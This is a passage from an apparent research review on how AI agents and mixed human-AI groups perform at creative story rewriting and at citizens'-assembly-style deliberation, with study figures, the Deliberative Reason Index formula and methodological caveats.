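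Shiiku and colleagues used a language model instead of simple bots and gave the groups a more open task. One network consisted of people, one of GPT-4o, and one of a mixture. Each network was a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, the person or model at each place in the grid chose a story from a neighbouring place, rewrote it creatively and passed it on. All the networks began with the same short story about a man called John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

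The GPT-4o network's stories were the most varied early on, but they lost that lead as they drifted toward space, with words such as "celestial" and "cosmic". The mixed network began with about as little variety as the human one, but its variety rose steadily and ended the highest. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key in their stories, while GPT-4o dropped them and invented new material, and together they kept producing new stories.

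However, the experiment seems to have run only one network of each kind, since a grid of 25 places over 25 rounds produces 625 stories and the human condition used exactly 625 people. Another mixed network might have developed differently. The researchers also measured variety by the words in the stories, so a new setting would count as variety even if the plot stayed the same. The mixed stories were also rated the least creative. On a five-point scale, other people gave them an average of 2.3, compared with 2.5 for the human stories and 3.6 for the AI-only ones.

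### Groups made up entirely of AI agents

Organizers might wonder whether a group that includes contributor agents needs any people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares discussions among AI agents with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy question. Groups of five agents held 1,320 discussions on 12 topics that assemblies had already covered, including climate policy, health care and urban planning. Before and after each discussion, the agents filled in the same survey as the citizens, rating arguments about the topic and ranking possible policies.

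Flechtner measured a group's diversity as the average distance between its members' survey answers. The citizens started at 18.8 and the agents at about 6.5, roughly a third as far apart. When each agent in a group came from a different family of models, the starting figure rose only to about 9.5. Flechtner set the models' temperature to zero, which may have lowered the agents' scores somewhat.

The small gain from mixing models contrasts with the product study, in which a pool of four companies' models nearly matched people. The measures differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are easy to reconcile, since models from different companies may suggest different products and still express similar opinions about health care. Mixing models is therefore a better remedy for agents that suggest ideas than for agents that stand in for people with different values.

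Citizens moved closer together during discussion, by about 1.2 points on average, while agents moved slightly further apart. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated rating of how respectful and well-reasoned the talk was, and a comparison group of people scored 2.98, so someone who read only the transcripts might think the agents had deliberated just as well.

To see whether discussion had improved the groups' reasoning, Flechtner used an existing measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of people, it compares how far they agree about the arguments with how far they agree about the policies. Both are correlations, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and the index is

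index = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations

If two people's argument ratings correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings also correlate at 0.8, the gap is zero and the index is 1. If their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the index is −0.2. Two people who disagree strongly about both can also score 1, so the index measures consistent reasoning rather than agreement.

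Discussion raised the citizens' index by about 0.10 and the agents' by about 0.03, but the agents improved only when their prompt explained in detail what good deliberation involves. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on contested questions of value, such as a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner also cites a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 models with 526 people one at a time. On average, the models' answers were less consistent than people's, although most models performed about as well as people.

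Giving the agents different characters corrected their initial lack of diversity but not their reasoning. Flechtner grouped real citizens' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent a profile based on one cluster. The agents then started at 27.7, further apart than the citizens had been, but discussion did not raise their index. They came to agree more about the arguments but not about the policies, whereas the citizens had converged more on policies than on arguments. The test covered only 60 discussions on three topics, but it tentatively suggests that an agent given a minority's opinions will not respond to new arguments as a member of that minority would.

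Comparing linked and unlinked rooms using AI agents in place of people would cost very little, even for thousands of sessions, but it could easily miss any homogenizing effect. Agents that start only a third as far apart as people have little variety for the links to remove, so linked and unlinked rooms might look the same even if links had a strong effect on real groups. All-AI rooms would be more useful for rehearsing a session, for example by planting a fact in one room and checking how many other rooms it reaches.
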